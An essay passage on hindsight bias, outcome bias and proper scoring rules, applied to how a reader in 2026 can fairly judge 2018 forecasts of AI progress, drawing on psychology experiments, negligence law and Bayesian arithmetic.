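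Seda and colleagues conclude that Fischhoff's experiment has low replicability. Their result casts doubt on the idea that a short passage about an obscure event will produce a sizeable bias in any population. There was already some reason to doubt this, since a comparison across four continents, cited by Wu and colleagues, found the bias everywhere except among German and Dutch participants, who may have been more familiar with the material. But the Brazilian result has little bearing on the Nixon experiment, in which people misremembered their own recorded forecasts, or on the courtroom experiments described below. One null result is also weak evidence against a successful replication twice its size and several decades of other studies. The bias is probably real on average, but its size varies a good deal, and a particular group of people may show hardly any of it.

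### Why knowledge of the outcome is hard to put aside

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three parts. *Memory distortion* is the belief that one predicted the outcome ("I said it would happen"). *Inevitability* is the belief that the outcome was bound to happen. *Foreseeability* is the belief that one could personally have seen it coming. Some experiments suggest that the three can occur separately, although Roese and Vohs describe this evidence as sparse. The division is useful for judging old AI forecasts because the written surveys remove only memory distortion. A reader looking at the 2016 answers can still think that rapid progress was inevitable, or that they would have foreseen it themselves.

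One explanation of hindsight bias is that new knowledge overwrites the knowledge behind the old estimate. When people learn an outcome, they connect it to what they already know, and the facts that fit it become easier to recall than the facts that don't. If they later can't remember their earlier estimate, they work it out again from what they know now. The new answer is closer to the outcome, and they get no sign that it has changed. Roese and Vohs think this updating contributes more to the bias than simple failures of recall do. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues pursued the same explanation in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (2025), a conceptual replication (a new study of the same idea rather than an exact copy) of 2023 work by Groß and colleagues. If the explanation is right, hindsight bias is a side effect of learning, and people can't avoid it just by being honest or careful.

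People also look for explanations, and a satisfying explanation makes an event seem more predictable. Roese and Vohs report that surprising outcomes can increase the bias if people then find a coherent explanation for them, even though one might expect people to remember being surprised. This may well apply to AI. Rapid progress surprised most researchers, and anyone who has since heard a neat explanation for it will find it harder to imagine how things looked without it.

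Self-interest can also distort judgement, in either direction. According to Roese and Vohs, people who had control over a bad result tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, which protects them from blame. Bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen, which makes them look perceptive. In the argument over long timelines, the researchers who made the forecasts have a motive to call the progress unforeseeable, and their critics have a motive to call it obvious.

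People who know how something turned out can still remember that it was once uncertain. Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009), in *Hindsight bias redefined*, showed people videos and short stories and recorded how likely an outcome seemed at successive moments, both to people who knew the ending and to people who didn't. Those who knew it were aware of the earlier uncertainty and right about how quickly the outcome had become more likely, but wrong about when it had become likely. Similarly, a reader may correctly remember that nobody was sure about AI in 2018 and still think there was as much evidence then as there was in 2020 or 2022.

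#### Do researchers show the bias about their own work?

Most participants in these experiments were students judging events they had no stake in. Scientists judging predictions in their own field might be less biased, or more. Roese and Vohs describe the evidence on expertise as mixed. The 1991 review found less bias among experts, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

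A recent study by Blank and colleagues, which Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* summarises, tested indirectly for hindsight bias among researchers. Many scientists now preregister their studies, which means they publicly fix their questions and analysis before seeing the results. One argument for preregistering is that researchers who don't will think they had expected their results all along. If so, researchers who preregistered should find their results less expected, on average, than those who didn't. Blank and colleagues asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed, and found practically no relation with preregistration (*r* = −.01). They concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

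That conclusion goes some way beyond the evidence. The correlation would also be near zero if researchers showed the bias and preregistration did nothing to prevent it. The summary also mentions no forecasts recorded before the results came in. The study still gives a reason not to assume that every researcher revises their own expectations in hindsight, but it is weaker evidence about how researchers judge other people's forecasts.

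### Judging a decision by its result

In the experiments on outcome bias, researchers tell participants the probabilities, so participants don't have to estimate them and can't revise them. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania fifteen medical decisions, including the bypass operation, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The students gave the doctor's decision to operate an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded, and the same decision −0.05 when the patient died. Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

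Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether one should take the outcome into account. Seven said no, but all seven had done so in their own ratings. Four of the eight believed that they had ignored the outcomes, yet all four had given higher ratings to the successes.

Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles, in which a fair roulette wheel decided the result and the gambler knew nothing that the students didn't. They did this because students might have suspected the doctor of knowing something they didn't, in which case a death would be a fair reason to doubt his judgement. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their average rating for taking the $200 was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The result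 of a fair spin is no evidence about the man's judgement, so these differences are hard to explain as anything but a bias.

The first experiment had only 20 participants, so the size of the effect was very uncertain. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person saw only one version, whereas the original students had seen both and often remembered their earlier answer. On the seven-point scale, participants rated the decision 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The effect was *d* = 1.10 when the doctor had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had.

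These effects are two to three times the average for hindsight bias, but they come from a single scenario and may not be typical. People who read about the failure still thought, on average, that the decision had been correct. Every group in the study was told the result, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from blaming failure and how much from praising success.

Unlike the 1988 participants, most of the online participants thought that outcomes *should* affect their rating of a decision, giving this an average of more than 4 out of 5. They were therefore following their own standard, though it is one that Baron and Hershey reject. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and they too rated the successful decision higher, by 1.71 to 0.96 (*d* = 0.64). Because this group was small, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1, but the result still suggests that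 people who accept the right principle don't always follow it.

Professionals with a lot at stake seem to make the same mistake. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Lefgren, Platt and Price found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it. A team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one point, so if the first coach has reason to change his tactics, the second usually does too. Coaches may partly be responding to owners and fans who want to see a reaction, but in that case it is the owners and fans who are biased. König-Kersting and colleagues found that people's trust in financial agents depended on how the agents' investments had turned out, even though chance alone had determined the returns.

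### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias has "no discernible effect" on it, according to Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). Researchers have also had little success with asking people to try harder, rewarding them for unbiased answers, or giving them repeated practice with feedback. Knowing about the bias and resolving to be fair to the forecasters of 2018 therefore probably helps very little.

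A better-supported remedy, known as "consider the opposite", is to explain how things might have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which doctors learned the correct diagnosis of a case and then judged how likely it had been. Those who first had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less bias, though still some.

Roese and Vohs call considering alternatives a consistently effective way to reduce hindsight bias, but other reviews are less favourable. Wu and colleagues counted five studies with a total of 18 questions. Considering alternatives significantly reduced the bias on 10 questions and significantly increased it on 2. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report a smaller bias overall than other studies.

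The method can backfire because people who find it hard to think of alternatives take this as a sign that the alternatives were implausible. Thinking of two ways events could have gone differently is easy and makes the actual outcome seem less inevitable, but people who struggle to think of ten may conclude that there were no real alternatives. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend stopping at two or three. Someone judging the 2018 forecasts might write down two specific ways AI progress could have stalled after 2018, and how the evidence of 2018 would look now if it had stalled.

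Another approach is to recover what people were paying attention to before they knew the result. Wu and colleagues showed one group blurred photographs that slowly became clearer, and asked whether each contained a person. Other participants then estimated how many in the first group had said yes. For photographs that the first group had found equally ambiguous, participants who had seen the sharp version first gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher when there was a person than when there wasn't. The gap was 18 points for participants who had only read the answer, and 8 for those who didn't know the answer. The bias shrank when the researchers showed participants where the first group had been looking.

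There is no eye-tracking data for old forecasts, but there are often written records from the time. Wu and colleagues mention a small 1987 study in which people showed less hindsight bias when they could read the notes they had made before learning the outcome. The equivalent for AI is to read what researchers wrote in 2018, including what they thought was promising and what worried them, rather than a history written since. Judges who don't know the outcome would be better still, but nearly everyone who could assess the evidence of 2018 knows what has happened in the eight years since.

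### How the law tries to judge conduct ex ante

Courts faced this problem long before psychologists did. In a negligence case, the harm has already happened, but the court must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care given what they should have known beforehand. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) explains the usual American test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (*B*) was less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by its size (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*. For example, if a flood would cause $1 million of damage and a precaution costs $100,000, failing to take it is negligent only if the chance of a flood was above 10%. The verdict depends on *P*, and hindsight bias makes *P* look larger than it was.

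Kamin and Rachlinski tested this with 76 Stanford students, who listened to a recorded hearing of about half an hour. A city had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay someone to watch it through the winter, in case ice and debris collected underneath and caused a flood. One group heard the evidence as a planning committee, before any flood. The others heard it as a jury, after the city had decided not to pay, a flood had damaged a bakery, and the owner had sued. Both versions used the same witnesses and standard of care.

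Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that only 24% of the planners thought the risk justified hiring an operator, but 56.9% of the jurors found the city negligent for not hiring one. The jurors also gave higher estimates of the probability of a flood. Some of the gap may have come from the different settings, since the planners were deciding whether to spend public money in advance, and the jurors were deciding whether to compensate a baker whose shop had flooded.

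The judge also warned some of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to consider how else things might have gone. This made no significant difference. With around 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no evidence that careful instructions will solve the problem.

A 1999 study by Hastie and colleagues found a similar gap, according to The Jury Expert. Participants judged a railroad that authorities had ordered to stop operating. Among those not told of any accident, 33% thought it should not be allowed to run. Among those told that it had kept running and that a train had crashed and spilled toxic chemicals, 67% called it negligent.

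Since instructions do little, courts sometimes try to keep the outcome from the jury. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes a case in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. A federal appeals court held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. Several judges disagreed because they thought the fact might help the jury decide how the driver had really moved. The outcome is harder to hide in a negligence case, because there would be no trial if nothing had gone wrong. Some scholars suggest holding one trial on whether the conduct was careless and another on the damage, but Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that the first jury could remain unaware of the accident.

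### Reading a 2018 forecast in 2026

Someone reading a 2018 forecast today is in much the same position as the jurors. Both biases are likely to make a long timeline seem less reasonable than it was, and Fischhoff's results give a rough idea of how much. Hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds his students gave it. If the evidence in 2018 supported a 10% chance of rapid progress, the odds were 1 to 9, and doubling them gives 2 to 9, or about 18%. The average multiplier ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 across the outcomes he tested, which would raise 10% to between 12% and 28%.

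Halving the odds would not correct for hindsight in every reader, because nearly 30% of the students who were told an outcome gave it no higher a probability than the average student who wasn't. The bias could be stronger in the AI case than in the experiments, because Fischhoff's students had just read about an obscure war, whereas a reader in 2026 has had years to absorb the outcome and the explanations for it. It could also be weaker, because studies using real events tend to find smaller effects than those using quiz questions. Someone who thinks the evidence of 2018 supported an 18% chance of rapid progress may have read it correctly, or hindsight may have raised their estimate from 10%, and they can't tell which by introspection.

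Outcome bias is easier to guard against than hindsight bias, at least in principle. A reader can decide what probability the evidence supported, then compare it with the forecaster's. That comparison doesn't depend on what happened afterwards, so a reader who still feels that a well-supported 10% was foolish has reason to distrust the feeling.

How much hindsight matters also depends on which forecast is being criticised. Hindsight bias could easily explain a disagreement over whether the evidence supported a 10% or a 20% chance of early arrival, but it is a much weaker defence of probabilities close to zero. Suppose a reader today thinks the evidence supported 10%, and hindsight has inflated the odds by a factor of 3.5, the largest average shift Fischhoff found. Without that inflation, the reader's estimate would be about 3%. That is still about 300 times the 0.01% that the median respondent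 in one version of the 2016 survey gave for full automation of labour within twenty years.

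## When the result is proper evidence about what was foreseeable

A result can be evidence about what people were in a position to foresee, so ignoring it altogether would also be a mistake. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is good reasoning of this sort. If he is right, the speed of AI progress should raise a reader's estimate of how strongly the evidence of 2018 pointed to it, though it is hard to say by how much.

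Hedden imagines a judge assessing someone, *A*, who made a forecast without knowing whether a claim *H* was true. He writes ES<sub>A</sub>(*H*) for the degree to which *A*'s evidence supported *H*, from 0 to 1, and *P* for the judge's own probabilities. The judge shows hindsight bias if, for some threshold *t* that counts as strong support,

P(ES<sub>A</sub>(*H*) > *t* | *H*) > P(ES<sub>A</sub>(*H*) > *t*)

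The vertical bar means "given that". In words, after learning that *H* is true, the judge thinks it more likely than before that the evidence strongly supported *H*. Hedden also gives a version that compares the judge's average estimate of the support before and after learning this, and his argument works for both versions.

He accepts that evidence can mislead, and that whether a claim is true doesn't affect how well the evidence supported it. But he argues that a judge who is unsure how strong that support was can learn about it from the result.

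### What the forecasters knew

Half of Hedden's argument is about judges who lack some of the forecaster's evidence. He assumes that evidence consists of truths, and truths can't entail a falsehood. A judge who learns that *H* happened can therefore rule out that the forecaster had conclusive evidence against it. He also assumes that a body of evidence picked at random is more likely to support truths than falsehoods. This assumption doesn't require the world to be orderly or easy to predict, and Hedden thinks anyone who rejects it will end up a sceptic about nearly everything.

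Outsiders rarely know all that the people involved knew. A long-serving railroad employee, for example, has noticed things about a stretch of track that no briefing could convey to jurors. If a train derails there, a juror should think it somewhat more likely that the employee had seen signs of danger. The inference would fail only in odd circumstances, such as if a demon had been planting misleading evidence.

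Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, had already made a similar argument about defendants in court, and he designed an experiment to show how large the effect should be. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black ones, another holds 25 red and 75 black, and a coin toss decides which to use. The experimenter draws a ball, shows it privately to one group, and puts it back. A second group should think there is a 50% chance that it was red. The experimenter then draws a red ball in front of everyone, which gives the second group evidence about what the first group saw earlier. The urn is now 75% likely to be the mostly red one, so the chance that the private ball was red rises to 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

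If the first group had shown everyone its ball, the public draw would have added nothing. Sanchirico therefore supports using a result this way only when the other person may have been in a position to know and is now unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Maggie Wittlin makes the related point that the value of evidence at trial depends on what other evidence is available. A witness who says the red car ran the stop sign adds little if there is a video.

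Much of the evidence available to forecasters in 2018 survives. Anyone can still read the papers, test results and survey answers, so the fast progress since then adds little evidence about what a typical survey respondent could have read. It is more useful as evidence about what people inside AI companies could have seen, because their unpublished results remain private. But their forecasts are evidence too. Someone who had seen private signs of fast progress would probably have given an early date, so a late date suggests that they hadn't seen any or hadn't recognized their significance.

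### What the known evidence supported

The other half of Hedden's argument is that a judge with every document the forecaster had can still be unsure how strongly those documents supported *H*, because nobody can tell just by looking at a body of evidence what probability it supports.

Hedden's clearest example is about someone who has half forgotten her statistics course. She has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer, and wants to estimate the risk by regression, a standard method for working out how one quantity depends on others. She can't remember which of two ways to write the formula for one step. One gives exposed people a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. She thinks each is equally likely to be right, so she is 50% confident that a particular exposed person will get the cancer. Then she learns that the person did. Hedden says that she should become more confident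 in 0.999. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, her confidence in it should rise from 50% to 99.9%. If 0.999 is right, her data already supported it before she learned the result.

People who agree on the data can still be unsure how much weight to give a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. If the simpler theory turns out to be true, that is some evidence that simplicity deserved more weight. Similarly, someone judging a 2018 forecast might know every AI paper published by then and still be unsure how to weigh rapid progress on narrow tasks against the lack of general ability.

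Hedden adds an argument from symmetry. Most philosophers who write about this agree that learning how strongly your evidence supports a claim should often change your confidence in it. If *B* makes *A* more probable, then *A* makes *B* more probable, because P(*A* | *B*) > P(*A*) exactly when P(*B* | *A*) > P(*B*). So if learning that the evidence strongly supported fast progress would have made someone more confident of fast progress, learning that fast progress happened should make them more confident that the evidence strongly supported it.

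#### How far an estimate may move

None of this justifies a large shift in the estimate of what was foreseeable. Suppose a judge thinks the evidence of 2018 is equally likely to have supported a 10% or a 40% chance of fast progress, so the judge's average estimate is 25%. If fast progress then occurs, the 40% reading becomes four times as likely as the 10% reading, because fast progress was four times as probable on that reading. The judge should now give the 40% reading a probability of 80%, which makes the new average 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%.

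A judge who had been split evenly between 10% and 15% would learn much less from the result. The judge's confidence in the 15% reading would rise from 50% to 60%, and the average of the two readings, weighted by confidence, from 12.5% to 13%.

| Readings the judge thought equally likely | Average estimate before | Average estimate after fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| 25% only | 25% | 25% |
| 10% or 15% | 12.5% | 13% |
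| 10% or 40% | 25% | 34% |
| 1% or 19% | 10% | 18% |

The increase equals the variance of the judge's estimate (the average squared distance from the mean) divided by the mean. In the 10% or 40% case, each reading is 0.15 from the mean of 0.25, so the increase is 0.15² ÷ 0.25 = 0.09, or nine percentage points. A judge with no doubt about what the evidence supported has a variance of zero and should not change their estimate.

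This calculation assumes that the judge, before knowing the outcome, would have given fast progress the probability the evidence supported. If progress had stalled instead, the same judge should have lowered the average from 25% to 22%. A critic who raises the estimate after fast progress, but would not have lowered it after a stall, is not following Hedden's argument.

The last row of the table roughly matches the typical shift among Fischhoff's students. A shift of that size is reasonable for a judge who thought 1% and 19% were equally good readings of the evidence. AGI is uncertain enough that some judges may have been that unsure. A judge who was confident that the right reading was close to 10% can't justify a shift that large.

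#### Could an ideal reasoner be unsure?

Hedden considers the objection that a perfectly rational person would never doubt what evidence supports. Facts about what evidence supports seem to be knowable by thought alone, like the truths of logic, and a perfect reasoner would know everything that can be known that way. The usual mathematical models of rational belief assume certainty about logic. On this view, Hedden has only described how people should cope with their own failings.

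He replies that perfect logic might not be enough, since it may not show how to trade off simplicity against fit. He also borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a flawless reasoner proves a theorem and then learns that her coffee contained a drug that makes 99% of people commit subtle logical errors without noticing. She made no error, but it would be unreasonable for her to be certain of that, so it seems unreasonable for her to be certain of the theorem.

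Hedden admits that this argument is not conclusive. Even if the objection succeeds, it matters little here, because nobody judging the 2018 forecasts is a perfect reasoner. Hedden points out that imperfect people would still be right to respond to their uncertainty by learning from results.

### Estimating one's own earlier opinion

Sanchirico thought that the argument applied only to judgements about other people. He called it irrational to use the outcome to work out what you yourself would have thought without knowing it. Kevin Dorst disagrees in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* (2024), because people are often unsure of their own opinions.

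Dorst starts with an example about someone else's opinion. Readers who don't know whether he likes broccoli might guess that his brother would put the chance that he does at 60%. Once Dorst tells them that he does like it, they should raise that guess to perhaps 80% or 90%, since his brother probably knew. Dorst thinks the same reasoning applies to one's own past opinions. People who say "75%" about a political question aren't certain that their real opinion is exactly 75%. If they trust their judgement at all, they should expect their real opinion to have leaned toward the truth. So when the event happens, they should conclude that they were probably a little more confident than they had thought.

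Let *e* be the event, P(*e*) the person's original probability for it, and E an average weighted by probability. Dorst proves that E(P(*e*) | *e*) > E(P(*e*)) if and only if P(*e*) and the truth of *e* have positive covariance, meaning that, in the person's own view, the two tend to go together. The original opinion stays fixed, and only the person's estimate of it changes. The estimate changes by the covariance divided by the probability of *e*, which in the AI example is the same nine points as before.

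Dorst's argument does not apply when people know exactly what they thought, as they do about a fair coin, or when they have reason to distrust their judgement. He also leaves open whether people shift by the right amount. His argument matters less for the recorded survey answers than for researchers who wrote nothing down and now say they half expected what happened. Knowing the result may justify them in being slightly more confident that they did.

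### Do people move further than they should?

Mikkel Gerken's *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024) defends the psychologists against Hedden. Gerken restates Hedden's main insights as two principles, and argues that researchers often recognise them, use them in their explanations and design their studies around them. He concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases.

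Baron and Hershey's study of medical decisions and gambles supports him. They distinguished between what only the decider knows, what only the judge knows and what both know, and noted that a result can properly change a judge's beliefs about what the decider knew. To rule this out, they stated the odds and told participants that they had all the relevant information. The outcome still affected the ratings, as it did in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues.

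Sanchirico is less satisfied with the experiments, because participants may have imagined that a doctor knew something about the patient that the written case left out. He accepts that one of Baron and Hershey's experiments had adequate controls, but suspects that some people used "good decision" to mean one that turned out well. He also thinks that part of the gap in the drawbridge experiment could have been reasonable. The city had been operating the bridge for months, so jurors could sensibly infer from the flood that the city had known something about how debris collected there.

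Hindsight experiments are harder to defend than experiments with stated odds. When everyone reads the same passage, they know what the evidence was but can still be unsure what it supported. Even when students are asked to guess other students' answers, learning the result can reasonably shift their guesses somewhat because, as Hedden observes, people's confidence tends to follow their evidence.

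The variance rule gives a rough check on the size of the shifts. To justify the rise from 33.8% to 57.2% for a British victory over the Gurkhas, one of Fischhoff's students would have had to be evenly split between two readings of the passage, one giving the British about a 6% chance and the other about 62%. That is a lot of doubt about a short passage. The average shift of 10.8 points is easier to justify. Each event had four possible endings, so the average starting estimate was about 25%, and an even split between roughly 9% and 41% would be enough. Nobody measured how unsure the students were, so some of that average shift may have been reasonable.

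Gerken is therefore right that psychologists did not overlook the legitimate use of results, and the experiments with stated odds show a real bias. But those experiments don't show that every measured shift was a mistake. Hedden accepts that people may shift their judgements too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. Sanchirico raises the possibility that people learn too little from results in the legitimate way and the bias makes up for it, in which case removing the bias would make their judgements worse. That would be a reason to calculate the adjustment openly, since the two errors are unlikely to cancel exactly.

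### When a result reflects on the decision

The same reasoning applies to decisions. In *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), Hershey and Baron wrote that when a decision maker has, or ought to have, more information than the judge, the outcome can be "a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality". In their earlier paper, they had observed that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. If we know only that a decision ended in disaster, it is reasonable to suspect that someone decided badly.

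Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, accused them of a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of concluding that a bad result must have come from a bad decision because bad decisions lead to bad results. An example from Wittlin shows when the probabilistic inference is sound. Suppose half of 200 decisions are good. Three-quarters of the good ones turn out well, and three-quarters of the bad ones turn out badly. Of the 100 bad results, 75 came from bad decisions, so someone who sees a bad result should raise the probability that the decision was bad from 50% to 75%.

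But suppose only 20 of the 200 decisions were bad. They would produce 15 bad results, and the 180 good decisions would produce 45, so only a quarter of the bad results would come from bad decisions. A bad result would still be evidence, since it would raise the probability that the decision was bad from 10% to 25%, but anyone who concluded that the decision was probably bad would be committing the fallacy that Lipshitz describes.

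How strongly a bad result suggests carelessness depends on how much more often careless people get it than careful people do. Wittlin compares three advisers whose clients asked for a safe investment. One investment loses 2% of its value, another 40% and the third 99%. Competent advisers often lose 2%, so that loss is almost no evidence against the first adviser. They rarely lose 40% on something safe, and a near-total loss suggests fraud.

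A result can also help check a claim about what the decision-maker knew. If a police officer says he searched a car because he smelled burnt marijuana, whether he found any is evidence about whether he really smelled it.

The result doesn't help a judge who already knows the odds, as in the roulette gambles. It also can't settle how much risk is acceptable. In another of Wittlin's examples, one treatment costs $1 million and has a 25% chance of saving a patient, and another costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance. Whether the patient lives doesn't show which treatment was the better use of money.

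The result is also no evidence of skill, good or bad, if skill could not have helped. Wittlin discusses a weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a day that stays dry. If it stayed dry for reasons that no meteorologist of the time could have understood, a good forecaster was no more likely to get it right than a bad one, so the dry day is no evidence of how good this one was. If we don't know why it stayed dry, it is weak evidence. People who say that nobody could have foreseen fast AI progress are in effect claiming that 2018 was like the first case. They need to show this from the evidence of the time, because the forecasts could have failed in either case.

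### Counting the result once

A judge may use the result but should count it only once, and it is easy to count it twice without noticing. If hindsight has already raised a reader's estimate to 18%, raising it further because fast progress happened would count the same fact again. It is safer to start from a range that informed people wrote down at the time.

The choice of cases can also lead to double counting. Drivers who have hit another car are more likely to have been negligent than drivers in general. A juror can start from the rate of negligence among all drivers and raise it because of the collision, or start from the higher rate among drivers who collided, but shouldn't start from the higher rate and then raise it for the same collision. People are re-examining the 2018 forecasts largely because progress has been fast. Someone who starts by assuming that notorious failed forecasts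 are usually careless has already counted the failure, and can't count it again as evidence of carelessness.

AI's successes in mathematics, programming and other fields also don't count as separate results here if they share the same causes. In the 10% or 40% example, counting one burst of progress as two independent successes would raise the average estimate from 34% to 38%, although nothing new had happened.

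A judge should state how much the result changed their estimate of the probability that the evidence supported at the time. If they began with "10% or 40%, equally likely", their estimate should rise from 25% to 34% once the event has happened, and other people can challenge the range or check the arithmetic. If they say only that the evidence looks stronger now, readers can't tell how far the estimate moved.

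Even a correct adjustment doesn't show that a forecaster was unreasonable. Someone in 2018 who was reasonably torn between the 10% and 40% readings should have said 25%, because they didn't have the result that later favoured the higher reading. To criticise them for saying 25%, the judge has to give a reason for preferring 40% that someone in 2018 could have checked. The formula in the cancer example is that kind of reason, because the woman with the data could have looked it up before anyone told her who fell ill.

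## What a single outcome can show about a forecaster

Once the outcome is known, a judge can also grade the forecast itself by comparing the stated probability with what happened. Weather services can grade forecasters over thousands of days. The first arrival of AGI is a single event, so a grade based on it is much harder to interpret.

### Scoring a probability

The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 12% chance to an event that happened scores 0.88², or about 0.77. If the event hadn't happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.12², or about 0.014. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of these squares, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains.

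The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a 12% forecast of an event that happened scores 2.12. A Brier score can't be worse than 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that happened gets an infinite penalty.

Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters can expect to do best by stating the probability they really believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend proper scores because they encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. For the Brier score, the algebra is short. Someone who believes *p* but states *q* expects a score of

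p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if *q* equals *p*. Shading the forecast in either direction makes the expected score worse.

Other scores that look reasonable don't have this property. Suppose the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square. Someone who believed 12% would expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, but only 0.12 for saying 0%, so the score would reward false certainty. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) simulates forecasts for 10,000 products that eventually fail. One forecaster used the best available information correctly. Another had the same information but always expected failure too soon. The first forecaster ranked top under two proper scores, but below the second under an improper one.

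But a proper score favors the better forecaster only on average. If a forecaster correctly gives an event a 12% chance, her expected Brier score is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.11. She scores 0.014 if the event doesn't happen and 0.77 if it does. So even though she did nothing wrong, she has a 12% chance of a score about seven times worse than she expected.

A judge can't tell whether a score of 0.77 is poor without knowing what a perfect forecaster would have scored, which depends on how predictable the event was. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) concludes that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't establish whether a single forecaster had the right probabilities. Critics and defenders of long timelines disagree about how predictable AI progress was in 2018, so the score can't settle their argument.

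### Passing a test without knowing anything

*An informational Ponzi-scheme* (Silva, 2020) gives a simple example of a test meant to separate people who know something from people who are bluffing. A self-proclaimed expert states the chance of rain tomorrow. She passes if she says 50% or more and it rains, or if she says less than 50% and it stays dry. A bluffer who picks a number at random passes half the time. A real expert passes more often, unless the true chance of rain is 50%, in which case she also passes half the time.

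The test is still informative for a judge who has some idea of which probabilities are likely. If every true chance of rain from 0% to 100% is equally likely, a real expert passes 75% of the time. A judge who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a forecaster was bluffing should then raise it to two-thirds if the forecaster fails. (Silva's text gives three-quarters, apparently by mistake.) One failure is therefore only weak evidence of bluffing.

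Even good calibration over many forecasts doesn't prove that a forecaster understands what she is predicting. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses her forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, while knowing nothing about what causes them. The randomness is essential because, if she followed a fixed rule, someone who knew the rule and controlled the weather could make it rain whenever she gave a chance of rain below 50% and keep it dry whenever she gave one above 50%.

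The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If Nature had to announce how it would choose the weather, including any randomness, the forecaster could be calibrated by forecasting the resulting probabilities. The minimax theorem applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It implies that the forecaster also has a random strategy that keeps her calibrated without the announcement.

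Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result beyond calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of events and almost always passes a person who states the true probabilities, whatever those are. For every such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about those probabilities has a method of passing just as reliably, no matter how the events turn out.

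When there is only one event, a bluffer can pass any test that rarely fails true experts. Suppose a judge wants to wrongly fail a true expert no more than 5% of the time. The judge can't fail someone for giving 12% to an event that happened, because if 12% was correct, that rule would fail a true expert 12% of the time. The judge can fail someone who gave 0.5%, because if 0.5% was correct, that rule would fail a true expert only 0.5% of the time. But a bluffer can always pass by saying 50%.

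These theorems are about people who know the test and set out to beat it, and nobody suspects the 2016 survey respondents of that. The theorems show that a forecaster can pass a demanding test without knowing anything, but they don't show that this is common. They apply to successful forecasters as much as to unsuccessful ones, so someone who gave an early date for AGI in 2018 and now looks right hasn't shown that they understood AI.

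*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows that testing can work again if the judge can rule out enough possibilities beforehand. To do this, the judge needs a theory that limits how events could unfold, and has to reject any forecast that doesn't fit it. The best tests compare the forecaster with an imaginary observer who accepts the theory but has no other strong opinions. The forecaster passes if she gave the actual sequence of events a higher probability than the observer did.

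Without such a theory, a bluffer can pass this comparison too. Ten yes-or-no events can turn out in 1,024 ways. The bluffer picks one at random, calls it impossible, and makes all the others slightly more probable than the observer does. She passes unless the outcome she picked happens, which gives her a 99.9% chance. Her margin would be tiny, however, which is a reason to look at how far one forecaster beat another as well as who won. Weather forecasters have well-tested theories to limit the possibilities, but in 2018 there was no agreed theory of how quickly AI could develop.

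### Comparing two forecasters

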